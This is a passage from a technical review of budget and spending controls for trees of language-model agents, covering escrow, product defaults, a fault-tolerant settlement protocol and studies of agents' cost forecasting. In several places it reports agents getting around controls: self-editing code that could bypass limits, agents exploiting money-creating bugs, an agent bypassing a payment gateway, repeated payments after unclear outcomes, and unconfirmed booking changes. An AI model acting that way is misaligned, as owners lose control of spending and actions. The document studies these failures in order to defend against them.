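That protects an owner from careless code but not hostile code. Any code that can call the budget-creation function can create a budget from nothing, so a coding agent that can edit its own program could get around the limit. The library also works only within one running program, and none of the 21 frameworks in the catalogue is written in Rust.

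Splitting the budget could also stop every child from running. With 60 units, each child got 20, less than the 31 it had to reserve, so none ran. With the shared balance, one child ran. After its call settled, 37 units remained, so a second could have run if the refused children had waited and tried again.

A shared balance sets nothing aside for any one child, the same weakness described earlier for Linux control groups. Khan also connected the library to Rig, an existing Rust framework for building agents, and ran four agents at once on a shared budget of 5 cents. They spent 4 cents in total, but one agent made 11 calls and another only 2.

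The timing of the check had a larger effect than the choice of language. Khan ran a task prone to retry loops under a cap of 2 cents, and all five existing methods of limiting agents exceeded the cap in all 30 runs. Three of them counted steps or turns, which is a poor measure of cost when some calls are far longer than others. In a similar test with a lower cap, one such limit let spending reach almost 14 times the cap. The other two tracked spending but checked it only after each call. Khan's library refused the call that would have exceeded the cap. Agent Contracts did the same in a separate test, where Khan had it check each call in advance.

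### The price of reserving the maximum

To refuse a call safely, the system has to reserve at least as much as the call could cost. Khan's default method counts the bytes in the request, which normally outnumber the tokens, and may add a safety margin. It also assumes the model will write the longest answer allowed. Khan summarises the reservations as 4 to 6 times the actual cost. Over 5,190 calls, the average was 6.2 times and the median 2.5, so the system reserved far more than necessary for a minority of calls.

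The system returns the excess at settlement, but until then no other agent can use it, so escrow and cautious estimates work badly together when each agent's share is small. Suppose a tree has 60 cents, and each call costs 5 cents but reserves 30. Only two calls can run at once, although the money would pay for twelve. If the agents make their calls one after another, the tree stops after seven, because 25 cents are left and the next call needs to reserve 30. Those 25 cents would hardly matter on a budget of $60, but if a parent divides $6 among ten children, each child can end up with 25 cents it cannot spend, which leaves over 40 percent of the budget unused.

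Khan's single-agent test with Rig shows the same effect. An agent with a budget of 5 cents spent 4.04 cents completing 22 of 40 tasks, and the other 18 were refused. At the average cost per task, the unspent 0.96 cents would have paid for about five more.

Better cost estimates reduce the waste. An estimator that adjusts to earlier calls lowered the median reservation to 2.1 times the true cost. Asking the provider to count the tokens first lowered the reservation almost to the true cost, but added 0.9 to 1.7 seconds to each call.

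None of these methods works reliably for models that reason before they answer. Providers charge for the hidden reasoning tokens, which can outnumber the visible ones by 5 to 50 times, and according to Khan the usual limit on answer length doesn't cover them. Suppose the system reserves for a child's limit of 1,000 tokens, and the child writes 500 but uses another 10,000 for reasoning. The provider then charges for 10,500 tokens, more than ten times the number reserved. Some providers let customers limit the reasoning, and the system can then reserve for that limit. Khan saw reservations of 12 to 40 times the actual cost on such work.

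Settlement also depends on the provider reporting usage correctly. Khan cites four reports of missing or wrong usage figures in one framework and simulates the consequences. When the reported cost was half the true cost, 666 of 1,000 sessions exceeded their cap, by 14 percent on average. When it was a fifth of the true cost, every session exceeded its cap, by 138 percent on average. Comparing the records with the actual bill after every three calls reduced the average excess in that case to 23 percent. This requires prompt billing data, but AWS's cost data can be a day old. A cancelled or lost reply may also leave the system with no usage figure.

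### Checking the plan before the first call

If a program plans its tree of agents in advance, it can check the budgets before any agent starts. *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (Talluri, Anne and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this for agents that write software. The system examines the code it must change, then chooses between a single agent and several. Each agent has six limits, and the system adds up the children's limits and compares the totals with the parent's.

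| | Model turns | Tool calls | Tokens | Seconds | Retries | Handoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | 30 | 100 | 500,000 | 300 | 5 | 3 |
| First child | 15 | 50 | 100,000 | 120 | 2 | 1 |
| Second child | 5 | 15 | 10,000 | 30 | 1 | 0 |
| Third child | 10 | 35 | 50,000 | 60 | 2 | 1 |
| Left for the parent | 0 | 0 | 340,000 | 90 | 0 | 1 |

The plan passes only if the parent takes no turns of its own, since the children's turns add up to exactly 30. That is possible when ordinary code coordinates the work. Adding a fourth child with even one turn would make the plan fail, and the owner would find out before spending anything. The check visits each agent and each link between agents once, so it stays quick for a large tree.

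Talluri and colleagues prove that a tree that passes stays within the root's budget, regardless of retries. The proof assumes that every tool call has a fixed, known cost. Calls to language models don't, because the same prompt can produce a short answer or a long one. If costs vary, Talluri and colleagues claim only that the tree stays within budget on average and that large overruns are unlikely.

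The proof also relies on a tracker that stops a running agent when it reaches its own limit. As described, the tracker checks before each turn only whether the agent has already reached a limit, so it has the same gap as Hemanth HM's budget check. The check before the run starts catches plans whose budgets don't add up, but it can't replace a reservation for each call.

The evaluation mostly measures how well the system chooses the shape of the tree. The system also completed all five multi-step jobs it was given in a simplified test environment, using about 6,000 tokens on each. The standard setting allows a single agent 100,000 tokens, so these jobs can hardly have tested the token limits.

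A plan made in advance also leaves out agents that parents decide to start partway through the work. A parent that needs another child then has to submit a new plan or give the child part of its own share.

### Concordat and the negative allowance

*Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026), a Python library, deducts budget from the parent at each handoff. It represents an agent as a series of states, each with its own list of permitted tools, and offers the model only the tools on the current list. A refund agent, for example, can't propose a refund until it has verified the customer's identity.

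Each agent can have limits on tokens, tool calls and dollars. When an agent hands work to a child agent, the library subtracts the child's allowance from the parent's, and the child must have a limit on every resource that is limited for its parent. Before each model call, the library also caps the length of the answer at the agent's remaining tokens, but the tokens in the request can still take the agent over its limit.

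In version 0.0.3, the library accepted negative amounts. If a parent with 50,000 tokens handed a child −20,000, the library subtracted this from the parent's budget and left it with 70,000. The two budgets still added up to 50,000, so a check on the sum would have missed the error. But a child with a negative budget can't return any tokens, and the parent could spend 20,000 that nobody had given it. The same version also let an agent continue after its dollar budget had run out. Sikaroudi fixed both faults in version 0.0.4, which requires every amount to be finite and at least zero.

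The conservation rule therefore needs a companion rule that no balance may fall below zero. Khan's library satisfies the companion rule because it stores budgets as a type of number that can't be negative. Nobody has reported an agent exploiting the fault in Concordat, but agents in the Hayek machine did exploit bugs that created money.

Sikaroudi's experiments tested the lists of tools rather than the budgets. Simulated airline customers pressed an agent to skip a required confirmation. When the rule was only an instruction in the prompt, an agent running OpenAI's GPT-4.1 changed bookings without a clear "yes" in 13 of 50 tasks. When the library withheld the tools for changing a booking until the customer said yes, the agent never made an unconfirmed change, and about as many tasks succeeded. A limit on spawning can work the same way, by removing the tool for starting agents.

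### Default limits in current products

In Claude Code, a subagent at the maximum depth does not receive the tool for starting other subagents, according to Anthropic. OpenClaw, an open-source agent, also withholds the tool at its maximum depth. The default limits vary widely among Claude Code, OpenClaw and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

| Product | Levels below the main agent | Agents at once |
|---|---|---|
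| Codex (May 2026) | 1 | 6 in total |
| Claude Code | 3 | 20 subagents in total |
| OpenClaw (September 2026) | 5 | 5 children for each agent |

The figures for Codex come from OpenAI's *Subagents*, and those for Claude Code from Logan Kelly, who summarises Anthropic's documentation on the blog of Waxell, a software vendor. Users can change the defaults in all three products.

The most important difference is whether a limit applies to the whole tree or to each agent. Claude Code's limit of 20 covers every subagent in the tree. OpenClaw limits each agent to five active children and has another limit of eight running at once. In one of its configuration examples, the limit of eight is global, but according to OpenClaw's explanation elsewhere, each agent with children gets its own slots and doesn't share the root's. If so, the limit of eight never takes effect, because no agent may have more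 than five active children. A full tree with five children per agent and five levels below the root has 3,906 agents, including the root. At 50,000 tokens each, they would use about 195 million tokens.

Codex has the tightest limits, and by default its subagents cannot start subagents of their own. It used to start subagents only when the user asked for them. *Codex CLI v0.142 Delegation Modes and Token Budgets* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a newer setting that lets it start them whenever it predicts that delegation will help. The limits on depth and number still apply, so the setting makes Codex more likely to reach them but does not let it exceed them.

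Like the process limits in Linux, these numbers don't cap what a tree uses over time. If Claude Code replaces each of its 20 subagents every ten minutes, and each subagent uses 50,000 tokens, the tree uses about 6 million tokens an hour. Developers who build on Claude Code can set a spending limit in dollars, but Kelly notes that there is none by default. The subagents' requests do count toward the same usage limits as the main conversation, so an account's overall allowance is a hard cap on everything the customer runs.

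Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK* describes an optional limit on the number of turns for each kind of subagent. A subagent that reaches the limit returns what it has so far, marked as partial, and can continue later. Because stopping doesn't destroy the work, the limit is safe to set low, as with a KeyKOS meter.

Docker's *Budget* documents a fuller set of limits for Docker Agent, a program for running teams of agents. Again, there is no limit by default. An owner can cap spending, tokens and working time for a whole session. All the agents draw on the same budget, so starting more of them doesn't raise the limit. The owner can also set separate budgets for particular agents, but the whole run stops when any budget runs out, so a separate budget doesn't protect an agent from another one stuck in a loop.

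Docker Agent checks its limits between turns and lets a turn in progress finish, so Docker advises setting the limits slightly low. If an agent uses a model without a listed price, the program displays a warning but adds nothing to the recorded spending. An owner who relies on a dollar cap therefore has to enter a price for every private or unusual model.

Ye and Tan compared eight general-purpose frameworks and found that all of them could limit steps and running time, and could at least partly limit tokens. None had a budget in money or a rule that deducted a child's budget from its parent's.

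AWS's *AGENTCOST07-BP01 Implement automated cost controls with intelligent cutoffs* recommends stronger controls than most of these defaults. It advises owners to set limits per cycle of an agent's loop, per task and per day, and to check them before every call. The checks should run at a gateway outside the agent's program, so that a manipulated prompt can't make the agent skip them. AWS also suggests slowing agents down as they approach the daily limit and stopping only those that are clearly out of control. The three limits catch different failures. The accounting agent's cheap, rapid calls would have passed a limit on each cycle but not one on the whole task. The two agents that asked each other for clarification for eleven days would have reached a daily limit on the first day, provided the owner had set it below the $4,300 they spent.

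## Escrow when messages are lost: budget conservation across failures

Every budget in the previous section relies on the parent eventually learning what its child did. If the two run on different machines, the child's reply can get lost, and the parent then has to decide what to do with the budget it set aside. Taking it back after a while can let the tree overspend.

Zhu and Wang (2026) show how this happens with a budget of two payments in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*. A coordinating agent gives one each to workers A and B.

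| Step | Event | Coordinator's budget | A's budget | B's budget | Payments made |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The coordinator divides the budget | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | B makes a payment | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | A reserves its unit and sends a payment request | 0 | 0 (1 reserved) | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | No reply arrives, so the system declares A dead and refunds its unit | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | B receives the refunded unit and makes another payment | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
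| 6 | A's delayed payment goes through | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Each calculation in the table is correct. The workers' shares added up to two, B never spent more than it held, and the refund returned the one unit that A had reserved. A check like the one in Agent Contracts, which compares the children's budgets with the parent's, would pass at every step. The mistake was to treat silence in step 4 as proof that A's payment had failed.

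When the coordinator receives no reply, it can't tell whether the request never reached the bank or the bank accepted it and the reply is late. Waiting longer doesn't solve this.

Language-model agents often retry an action when they don't hear whether it succeeded. In *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) ran models from three families through 10,152 simulated tasks in which the outcome of a high-risk action, such as a payment, was unclear. The agents proposed an equivalent action again in 39.8 percent of the runs. The rate was 58 percent when the confirmation was lost and 46 percent after a timeout. Because the study made the outcome unclear in every run, these figures don't measure how often agents repeat payments in ordinary work.

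The usual protection is an idempotency key, an identifier that stays the same across retries so that the receiver can ignore duplicates. But *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out that an agent may rethink its plan after a timeout. It might change the details, split the request or switch tools, so the new attempt no longer matches the old key. A key wouldn't have prevented the overspending in the table either, because B's second payment was separate and had its own key.

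### Escrow in databases

Database designers faced a related problem in the 1980s. A program that changed a stock count usually locked the record until it finished, so other programs had to wait. This worked for transactions that took less than a second, but not for those held up by a customer's decision or a broken telephone line. O'Neil's *The Escrow Transactional Method* (1986) proposed reserving only the quantity a transaction needs, leaving the rest available to others.

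The database tracks the lowest and highest values the count could reach, depending on which open transactions commit. In O'Neil's example, a warehouse starts with 100 items.

| Event | Lowest possible stock | Highest possible stock |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 |
| The first order sets aside 50 | 50 | 100 |
| The second order sets aside 20 and requires that at least 30 remain | 30 | 100 |
| A customer starts to return 30 | 30 | 130 |
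| The first order goes through | 30 | 80 |
| The second order falls through | 50 | 80 |
| The return goes through | 80 | 80 |

While the second order is open, the database refuses to set aside another 20 for the first, because only 10 items might then remain.

O'Neil also describes a company doing business on several continents over unreliable lines. An escrow officer moves the money for a deal into a special account, and the company keeps using the rest. If a hurricane or a revolution cuts off a site, the officer returns the money only when it is clear that the other party can't have completed the deal in good faith. The refund in step 4 broke this rule.

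Bounded counters extend escrow to databases with copies at several sites. Balegas, Serra and colleagues (2015), in *Extending Eventually Consistent Cloud Databases for Enforcing Numeric Invariants*, give the example of a counter at 40 that must not fall below 10. The sites can therefore subtract 30 in total. If each of three sites receives the right to subtract 10, it can do so without contacting the others, and the counter can't fall below its limit. A site that runs low can request rights from another, which deducts them from its own share before sending them.

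In a test with a counter that started at 6,000, the bounded counters never exceeded their limit, but ordinary counters did, and by more as the number of clients grew. The cause was the same as in the fan-out race. *Stingray* (2025) uses bounded counters for cryptocurrency account balances.

A bounded counter protects a number inside the database, so the site that subtracts from it knows whether the subtraction happened. But an agent's payment happens at a bank, and the agent can't tell from its own records whether it went through. Zhu and Wang's protocol therefore adds rules for actions whose outcome is unknown.

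### From reservation to settlement

The protocol treats a budget as a set of individual units, each in exactly one place at any time. A budget can cover several resources, such as dollars and calls, which the protocol counts separately. Trusted software keeps the records, and agents can only make requests.

1. To fund a child, the software removes units from the parent's credit and sends them to the child. Neither can spend them on the way. A single permanent entry records whether the child accepted the transfer or the parent cancelled it, so both can't happen.
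2. Before the child acts, the software reserves the most that the action could cost. The reservation applies only to that action and that receiver, and it has an idempotency key for retries.
3. The software moves the reserved units into quarantine and signs a permit for the action. Only then does it send the request.
4. The gateway checks the permit and carries out the action at most once for each key.
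5. If a signed receipt arrives, the software charges the actual cost and returns the rest. If the gateway proves that the action didn't happen and never can, the software returns everything. Otherwise the units stay in quarantine, and an administrator may eventually forfeit them for good.

For the proof in the last step, the gateway must first block the request from ever being accepted. Zhu and Wang call this block a fence. A reply that the gateway has no record of the request is not enough, because the request might still be on its way.

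The software settles each action only once. Suppose an action reserves 1,000 cents and three calls, and the receipt shows that it used 730 cents and one call. The software returns the unused 270 cents and two calls. If the same receipt arrives again, nothing changes. If a later receipt for the same action gives the cost as 820 cents, the software rejects it.

The order of the steps determines what happens after a crash. If the software crashes between steps 2 and 3, it can safely release the reservation because it hasn't yet signed a permit. If it crashes after moving the units into quarantine but before sending the request, the units stay in quarantine even though the request was never sent. Sending the request first would be worse, because it would risk a payment that the budget doesn't cover.

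Under this protocol, A's unit goes into quarantine in step 3 of the example and stays there after the timeout. The coordinator has nothing to refund, so B can't pay again. A's late payment uses A's own unit, which brings the total to two payments. If A's request had been lost, B would have had to wait for the gateway's proof, and without it the tree would have finished with one payment unused. Agent libOS, described earlier, makes a similar choice when it charges the maximum for a model call whose outcome is unknown.

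A worker declared dead may also come back and try to use its old credit. Each credit therefore has a generation number, and after a fence the gateway refuses new requests from the old generation. The check has to happen at the gateway because a returning worker could send a request before learning that its credit was out of date. A request that the gateway accepted before the fence may still complete, so its units stay charged.

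### A balanced ledger is not enough

Zhu and Wang's first condition is that the units in all six possible places always add up to the number issued:

available + in transit + reserved + quarantined + committed + forfeited = issued

or, in symbols, A + T + R + Q + C + F = B. Committed units are those that paid for completed actions. Each resource has its own equation.

This is the conservation rule, but the unsafe history in the first table satisfies it too. At the end, the ledger shows two committed units out of two issued, although the agents have made three payments. The second condition therefore concerns the actions themselves. If Obs is the set of actions that the gateway has observed, then

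for every ι in Obs there is exactly one reservation o such that Covered(ι, o)

and no reservation covers two actions. A reservation covers an action if all its units are still in quarantine or forfeited, or if enough of them to pay the actual cost are committed. A's late payment fails this test, because the system had already refunded its unit and let B spend it.

Together, the two conditions limit what the tree can spend outside the ledger:

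actual cost of settled actions + maximum cost of unresolved actions ≤ C + Q + F ≤ B

Zhu and Wang prove that this holds at every moment, including in the middle of a crash, provided that a list of assumptions holds.

### Children with two parents

Some agents receive work from more than one parent. For example, two research agents might send their findings to the same reviewer, which also needs a budget. If the researchers share a credit of 40 units, each may report that 40 units remain. A reviewer that adds the two reports would get a budget of 80 units, although only 40 exist.

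The protocol avoids this by keeping track of which units each credit contains, as well as how many. It merges two credits with unit sets X₁ and X₂ only if the sets don't overlap:

X₁ ∩ X₂ = ∅

If one researcher holds units 1 to 40 and the other holds units 41 to 70, the reviewer can receive all 70, and both researchers lose theirs in the same step. If both reports refer to units 1 to 40, the software rejects the merge. Receiving a researcher's findings doesn't give the reviewer any claim on that researcher's budget.

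The merger must happen in a single step in one set of records. If the researchers hold their credits on different machines, they must first transfer them to one machine. The reviewer can instead keep the credits separate and charge each action to one of them.

### Branches that lose contact

Suppose one unit is still unassigned when the connection between two branches breaks, and each branch must answer requests using only its own records. If only one branch gets a request, it should approve it, since the unit is free. If both get requests, neither can tell that the other has one, so both approve and the tree spends the unit twice. Zhu and Wang conclude that no protocol can let either branch spend a shared unit during an outage and also guarantee that only one of them will.

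A branch that has lost contact can therefore safely spend only the units it already holds, which can leave much of the budget idle. If a root divides 100 units equally among ten branches and only three of them have work during an outage, those three stop after spending 30 units in total, while the other 70 go unused. Holding some units back at the root doesn't help, because the root can't send them to a branch it can't reach.

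The alternative is a central counter that approves every action. It wastes less budget, because any branch can use any unit, but a branch that loses contact has to stop at once. For a tree that runs in one data centre, where outages are usually short, a central counter is probably better. Dividing the budget in advance makes more sense when branches must keep working through an outage.

Branches can move budget between them with little delay while they are connected. In Balegas and colleagues' bounded counters, a site that runs low requests half the difference between its share and that of a better-supplied site, and no site transfers more than half of what it has. When three sites in America and Europe used up a counter of 6,000 this way, most operations were fast, and the few long delays became more frequent only as the counter neared its limit. Zhu and Wang suggest dividing budgets according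 to expected demand and rebalancing them before planned disconnections.

Quarantine can leave budget idle even without an outage. A faulty or hostile child can start actions whose outcomes never become clear, and each one ties up the most budget it could use. The child can tie up only its own units, so a cap on what one child may reserve limits how much budget it can leave idle.

### What the tests covered

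Zhu and Wang tested small versions of the protocol with a model checker, a program that tries every possible order of events. With two units and two actors, the checker explored 16,592 distinct states, including crashes and late completions, and found no violation. When they changed the rules to allow refunds after a timeout, it quickly found a sequence of events that violated the budget.

In a separate model of merging credits, Zhu and Wang deliberately allowed old certificates and skipped the check for overlap, and four units became eight. Because they removed both protections at once, we can't tell from this test how much each contributes.

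They also built a working prototype with two processes, one for the budget records and one for the gateway. Over ten test cases they killed a process nine times, for example just before or just after it saved a reservation. A separate checking program found no violations in these cases, but caught the fault when they added timeout refunds.

These results support the rules for quarantine and settlement more than those for delegation. The prototype didn't transfer credit between separate stores or merge credits, which an agent tree spread over several machines would need to do. The larger model gave each unit exactly one location by design, so checking it could not have revealed a unit in two places at once. A proof written by hand rules that out. Scripts, not language models, made all the agents' decisions, and nobody has tested the protocol in production. Zhu and Wang haven't released their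 test software, and both work for Accentrust, a company that develops technology for governing agents.

Xu and colleagues ran larger tests of a simpler system, CapLease, which keeps a permanent record of how often an agent may use each approval. They killed and restarted it in 12,000 trials, and duplicate actions occurred only when the receiver did not ignore repeated keys. An ordinary ledger on a server did equally well when it kept the same records, so the protection comes from the records rather than the form of the permission. Keeping the records added less than a millisecond per action on average.

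Marla and Bhatnagar (2026), in *Permission to Retry*, tested whether the software that restarts an agent affects its recovery. They ran the same 168 combinations of failure schedule, provider guarantee and recovery policy on LangGraph, a framework for building agents, and Temporal, a system that resumes programs after a crash. Every outcome they checked was the same on both. An owner therefore can't expect to fix an unsafe recovery policy by switching between the two.

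### What the proofs assume

The proofs' most important assumption is that every action that uses the budget passes through a trusted gateway. The agent in the DN42 case would have bypassed the gateway, but the ledger would still have balanced.

The gateway must also recognise repeated keys, block old requests and answer queries about earlier ones, and not every service can do all of this. If a service only issues receipts, the budget stays safe, but a lost receipt can tie up units forever. If the only evidence is the agent's own report, the protocol guarantees that the ledger adds up but not that it matches what happened.

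Each action also needs a maximum cost that the gateway can enforce, which rules out providers that set no limit on hidden reasoning. Receipts must be complete and accurate, and the stores must not lose or roll back saved data.

The gateway also has to detect when two different requests would have the same effect, such as the same payment made through a website and through an API. In Xu and colleagues' tests, 13.9 percent of equivalent requests initially went undetected. Matching rules written for each tool reduced this to 0.9 percent.

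Mistakes in trusted tool descriptions can do much more damage. Xu and colleagues' system allowed none of 9,584 unsafe test cases when the descriptions were correct, but 97 percent of them when the descriptions wrongly labelled tools that change things as read-only.

The guarantee applies to each original budget separately. If an owner with $500 to spend mistakenly issues two budgets of $500, the two trees can together spend $1,000 without breaking either condition.

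## Language-model agents as budgeters and bidders: BAGEN and EpochX

A budget notice or a price can guide an agent only if the agent can forecast the resources its work will use and act on the forecast. Suppose an agent with 50,000 tokens left can finish a report in two ways, one needing 30,000 tokens and the other 80,000. The notice helps only if the agent can tell which way needs fewer tokens. A bidder also needs a rough forecast of the resources it will use to name a sensible price.

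### Forecasts before the work starts

In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) had eight models estimate how many tokens they would need to repair 500 real software faults from SWE-bench, a standard test for coding agents. The agents could inspect the code before answering. The correlation between forecast and actual use was at most 0.39 (1 would be perfect), and every model tended to guess too low. The guesses were worst for input tokens, which make up most of the cost because an agent resends its whole growing history to the model with each call. Forecasting itself cost under 6 percent as much as the task for GPT-5.2, but more than twice as much for two older Claude models.

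Budgeting is difficult partly because the same task can cost different amounts on different attempts. Each model attempted each repair four times, and the most expensive attempt cost on average about twice as much as the cheapest. In extreme cases it used 30 times as many tokens. A parent that gives each child exactly the forecast amount will therefore usually give it too little. Giving more to a child that runs out isn't always worthwhile, because accuracy stopped improving at middling costs, and in the most expensive attempts the models kept viewing and editing the same files. An owner may get a better estimate by measuring than by asking the agent for a forecast. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) reports that a cheap probe can predict the cost of a new coding task.

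### BAGEN

In *BAGEN* (Budget-Aware Agent), Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested in three steps whether an agent forecasts better once it is partway through a task.

1. An agent attempts a task without a budget, while the researchers record every turn and its cost.
2. The researchers replay the recording up to each turn, tell the same agent what it has used so far, and ask for a lower and an upper bound on the remaining cost. The agent can instead answer "impossible" if it expects to fail within the budget.
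3. They compare the answer with the rest of the recording.

Replaying keeps the resources used for forecasting separate from those used for the task. But the agents were not told of any budget while they worked, so the study measures how well they forecast their resource use, not how well they limit it.

| Environment | Task | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | Push two boxes onto their targets on an 8 × 8 grid | 2,500 tokens |
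| Search-R1 | Answer questions that take several searches | 3,500 tokens |
| SWE-bench | Repair faults in real software | 160 turns |
| Warehouse | Manage a simulated manufacturer's stock and finances for 24 weeks | Money, time and storage space |

The five agents ran on models available in spring 2026: Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 Instant and Qwen3-235B. If a run succeeded and its true remaining cost was R, a forecast from L to U scored

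max(0, 1 − (U − L)/R)

as long as R lay between L and U, and zero otherwise. With 1,000 tokens to go, a forecast of 800 to 1,200 scores 0.6. A forecast of 600 to 900 scores zero because it misses, and one of 500 to 1,500 scores zero because it is too wide to be useful. Lin and colleagues also scored how well the agents distinguished runs that would succeed from runs that would fail.

Even the best combination of agent and environment, Gemini in Warehouse, produced intervals that contained the true cost only 50 percent of the time. The agents that did the tasks best were not always the best forecasters. On Search-R1, Opus solved 76 percent of the tasks and Sonnet solved 71 percent, but only 23 percent of Opus's intervals contained the true cost, compared with 37 percent of Sonnet's.

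Lin and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.35 between ability and forecasting, but they measure forecasting by interval accuracy in one place and by predicting success in another. They also say the figure covers 20 combinations of agent and environment, but only 15 have a success rate, because Warehouse has none. Their published results for those 15 give a correlation of about 0.45 on either measure. Nearly all of that correlation comes from Qwen, which had the lowest success rate in all three remaining environments. Among the other four agents, those that completed more tasks were no better at forecasting.

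The agents were usually too optimistic. Every agent underestimated the budget it still needed more often than it overestimated it, in every environment and at every stage. In runs that eventually failed, the agents still predicted success more than 70 percent of the time after using 60 percent of the budget. That rate fell sharply only in the last fifth of the run.

In Warehouse, where every run has 12 turns, Lin and colleagues compared the agents' forecasts with a simple calculation that multiplied the average amount used per turn by the number of turns left. The calculation was often as good as the agents at forecasting money, but the agents forecast storage space better, especially early on. The calculation can't be used for a coding agent, because nobody knows in advance how many turns the work will take.

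Late warnings can still save money. Lin and colleagues calculated what would have happened if the system had stopped each run when the agent first output "impossible".

| Agent | Failed runs stopped early | Tokens saved on failed runs | False alarms in successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 124 of 215 | 64% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 123 of 221 | 56% | 2.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 101 of 183 | 50% | 3.3% |
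| Qwen3-235B | 140 of 306 | 39% | 4.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 62 of 169 | 28% | 2.2% |

This rule would have lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. It saved the most in Warehouse and SWE-bench, and almost nothing in Search-R1, where most runs ended before any warning.

Training improved predictions of success more than estimates of resource use. After a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, learned from correct examples in Sokoban, its accuracy at predicting success or failure rose from 25.5 to about 90 percent. The share of its predicted intervals that contained the actual resource use rose from 10.5 to 47 percent, but only after further training that rewarded good forecasts. These skills transferred poorly, with models keeping only 17 to 36 percent of their score when they moved to another environment.

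For escrow, a wide interval may be better than a narrow one. When Lin and colleagues trained the model to give intervals 1,000 tokens wide, more than 90 percent contained the actual token use, although the midpoints were far off. A parent that reserves the upper end would rarely give its child too few tokens, but many of the reserved tokens would go unused.

### Does a larger budget help?

In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave an agent hard research questions and limited how many times it could search the web and open pages. In some runs, a tracker told the agent after each step how many searches and page views it had left. These are the results with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

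| Limit on each tool | Tracker | Correct answers | Average cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | No | 10.3% | 5.2 cents |
| 30 | No | 10.5% | 8.0 cents |
| 100 | No | 12.6% | 9.9 cents |
| 10 | Yes | 12.8% | 6.8 cents |

Raising the search limit from 10 to 100 barely helped an agent that wasn't told the limit. It stopped after an average of 14 searches, either because it had accepted an answer or because it was stuck. With the tracker, an agent limited to 10 searches did slightly better than one limited to 100 without it. At a limit of 100, the tracker raised accuracy to 14.6 percent, a small gain given that repeated trials varied by about a percentage point.

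At a limit of 10, the agent with the tracker spent about 30 percent more than the one without it. The tracker's message encourages the agent to make the best use of its resources, and the agent responded by using more of them. An owner wants this from a productive agent, but the same message might encourage a stuck one to continue.

A fuller system, which also plans and checks its work according to the remaining budget, scored 24.6 percent at a limit of 100. Part of this gain came from making further attempts after an answer had passed the system's own check. When the system stopped at the first such answer, it scored 18.7 percent.

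Li, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Spend Less, Reason Better*, leave less of the decision to the agent. Their program keeps a tree of partial solutions and asks the model to score the progress that each new step makes. If V is a branch's score and r is the fraction of the budget that remains, the program chooses which branch to extend with probability proportional to

V^(1/r)

Suppose two branches score 8 and 4. With the whole budget left, the program picks the better one two thirds of the time. With a quarter left, it compares 8⁴ with 4⁴ and picks the better one 94 percent of the time. The search therefore starts broad and narrows as the budget runs out, even if the model does not track its budget.

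With five tool calls per question, this method averaged 33.8 percent correct across four question sets. The usual alternative, making several separate attempts and taking the most common answer, scored 33.4 percent with 20 calls. At a limit of 10 calls, Li and colleagues added the parts of their method one at a time.

| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Separate attempts | 26.8% |
| Tree with branches chosen at random | 21.5% |
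| Tree with scores for progress | 30.9% |
| Tree with scores and the budget rule | 38.8% |

Unguided branching did worse than no branching because it spread a small budget over too many dead ends. A parent that starts subagents without judging their progress may waste its budget in the same way.

### TokenOps

Microsoft makes a related argument in its description of TokenOps, a system that tracks and limits the cost of agent runs. A cap prevents spending above a limit, but it doesn't improve how the agent uses the money below that limit or ensure that its answer is correct. An agent can stay within a $2 budget and still spend $1.99 repeating steps without making progress.

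TokenOps therefore tries to steer a run before stopping it. At about 80 percent of the budget, it switches to a cheaper model and tells the agent to answer from what it already has. If the next call could exceed the remaining budget, it lowers the limit on the answer's length or stops the run. In 27 test runs, the average cost fell from 6.8 to 1.4 cents, and the number that finished under the cap rose from 18 to 26. But finishing under the cap doesn't mean the answer was right. Microsoft also compared TokenOps with no controls rather than with a plain cap, so the results don't show how much the steering adds.

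Microsoft keeps language models out of these decisions because an agent shouldn't decide whether to stop itself, but the early-stopping rule in *BAGEN* relies on an agent doing that. The two approaches can work together if an agent's warning can end its run early but can never extend its budget.

### Language models as bidders

Fradkin and Krishnan (2026), in *MarketBench*, examined what happens when forecasts become bids. Six models estimated their chance of repairing each of 93 software faults and the tokens they would use. A program then calculated the lowest payment at which each model would expect to break even, if it were paid only for success and fined $2 for failure:

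bid = (token cost + $2 × (1 − p)) / p

where p is the model's own estimate of its chance of success. Each model bid alone against a random price limit between $0 and $1, and won at that price if its bid was lower.

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 each repaired 80.6 percent of the faults, but on average Gemini estimated its chance of success at 92.9 percent and GPT-5.2 estimated its own at 63.2 percent. Their predicted token costs were close to zero, so these estimates correspond to bids of about $0.15 and $1.16. An accurate estimate would have given a bid of about $0.48. Gemini won 84.6 percent of its auctions and GPT-5.2 won 5.4 percent. Gemini also predicted it would use about 1,800 tokens per task and used about 56,000.

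Gemini's overconfidence was profitable in this case because it usually succeeded, and it earned more than any other model. On harder tasks, the same overconfidence would cause large losses. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) describes an agent that estimated a 77 percent chance that it had succeeded when its true success rate was 22 percent. Under Fradkin and Krishnan's rules, such an agent would lose an average of more than $1.30 per task it won. Telling the models their past success rates and typical errors improved their forecasts, but their average profit stayed at about 8 cents per task.

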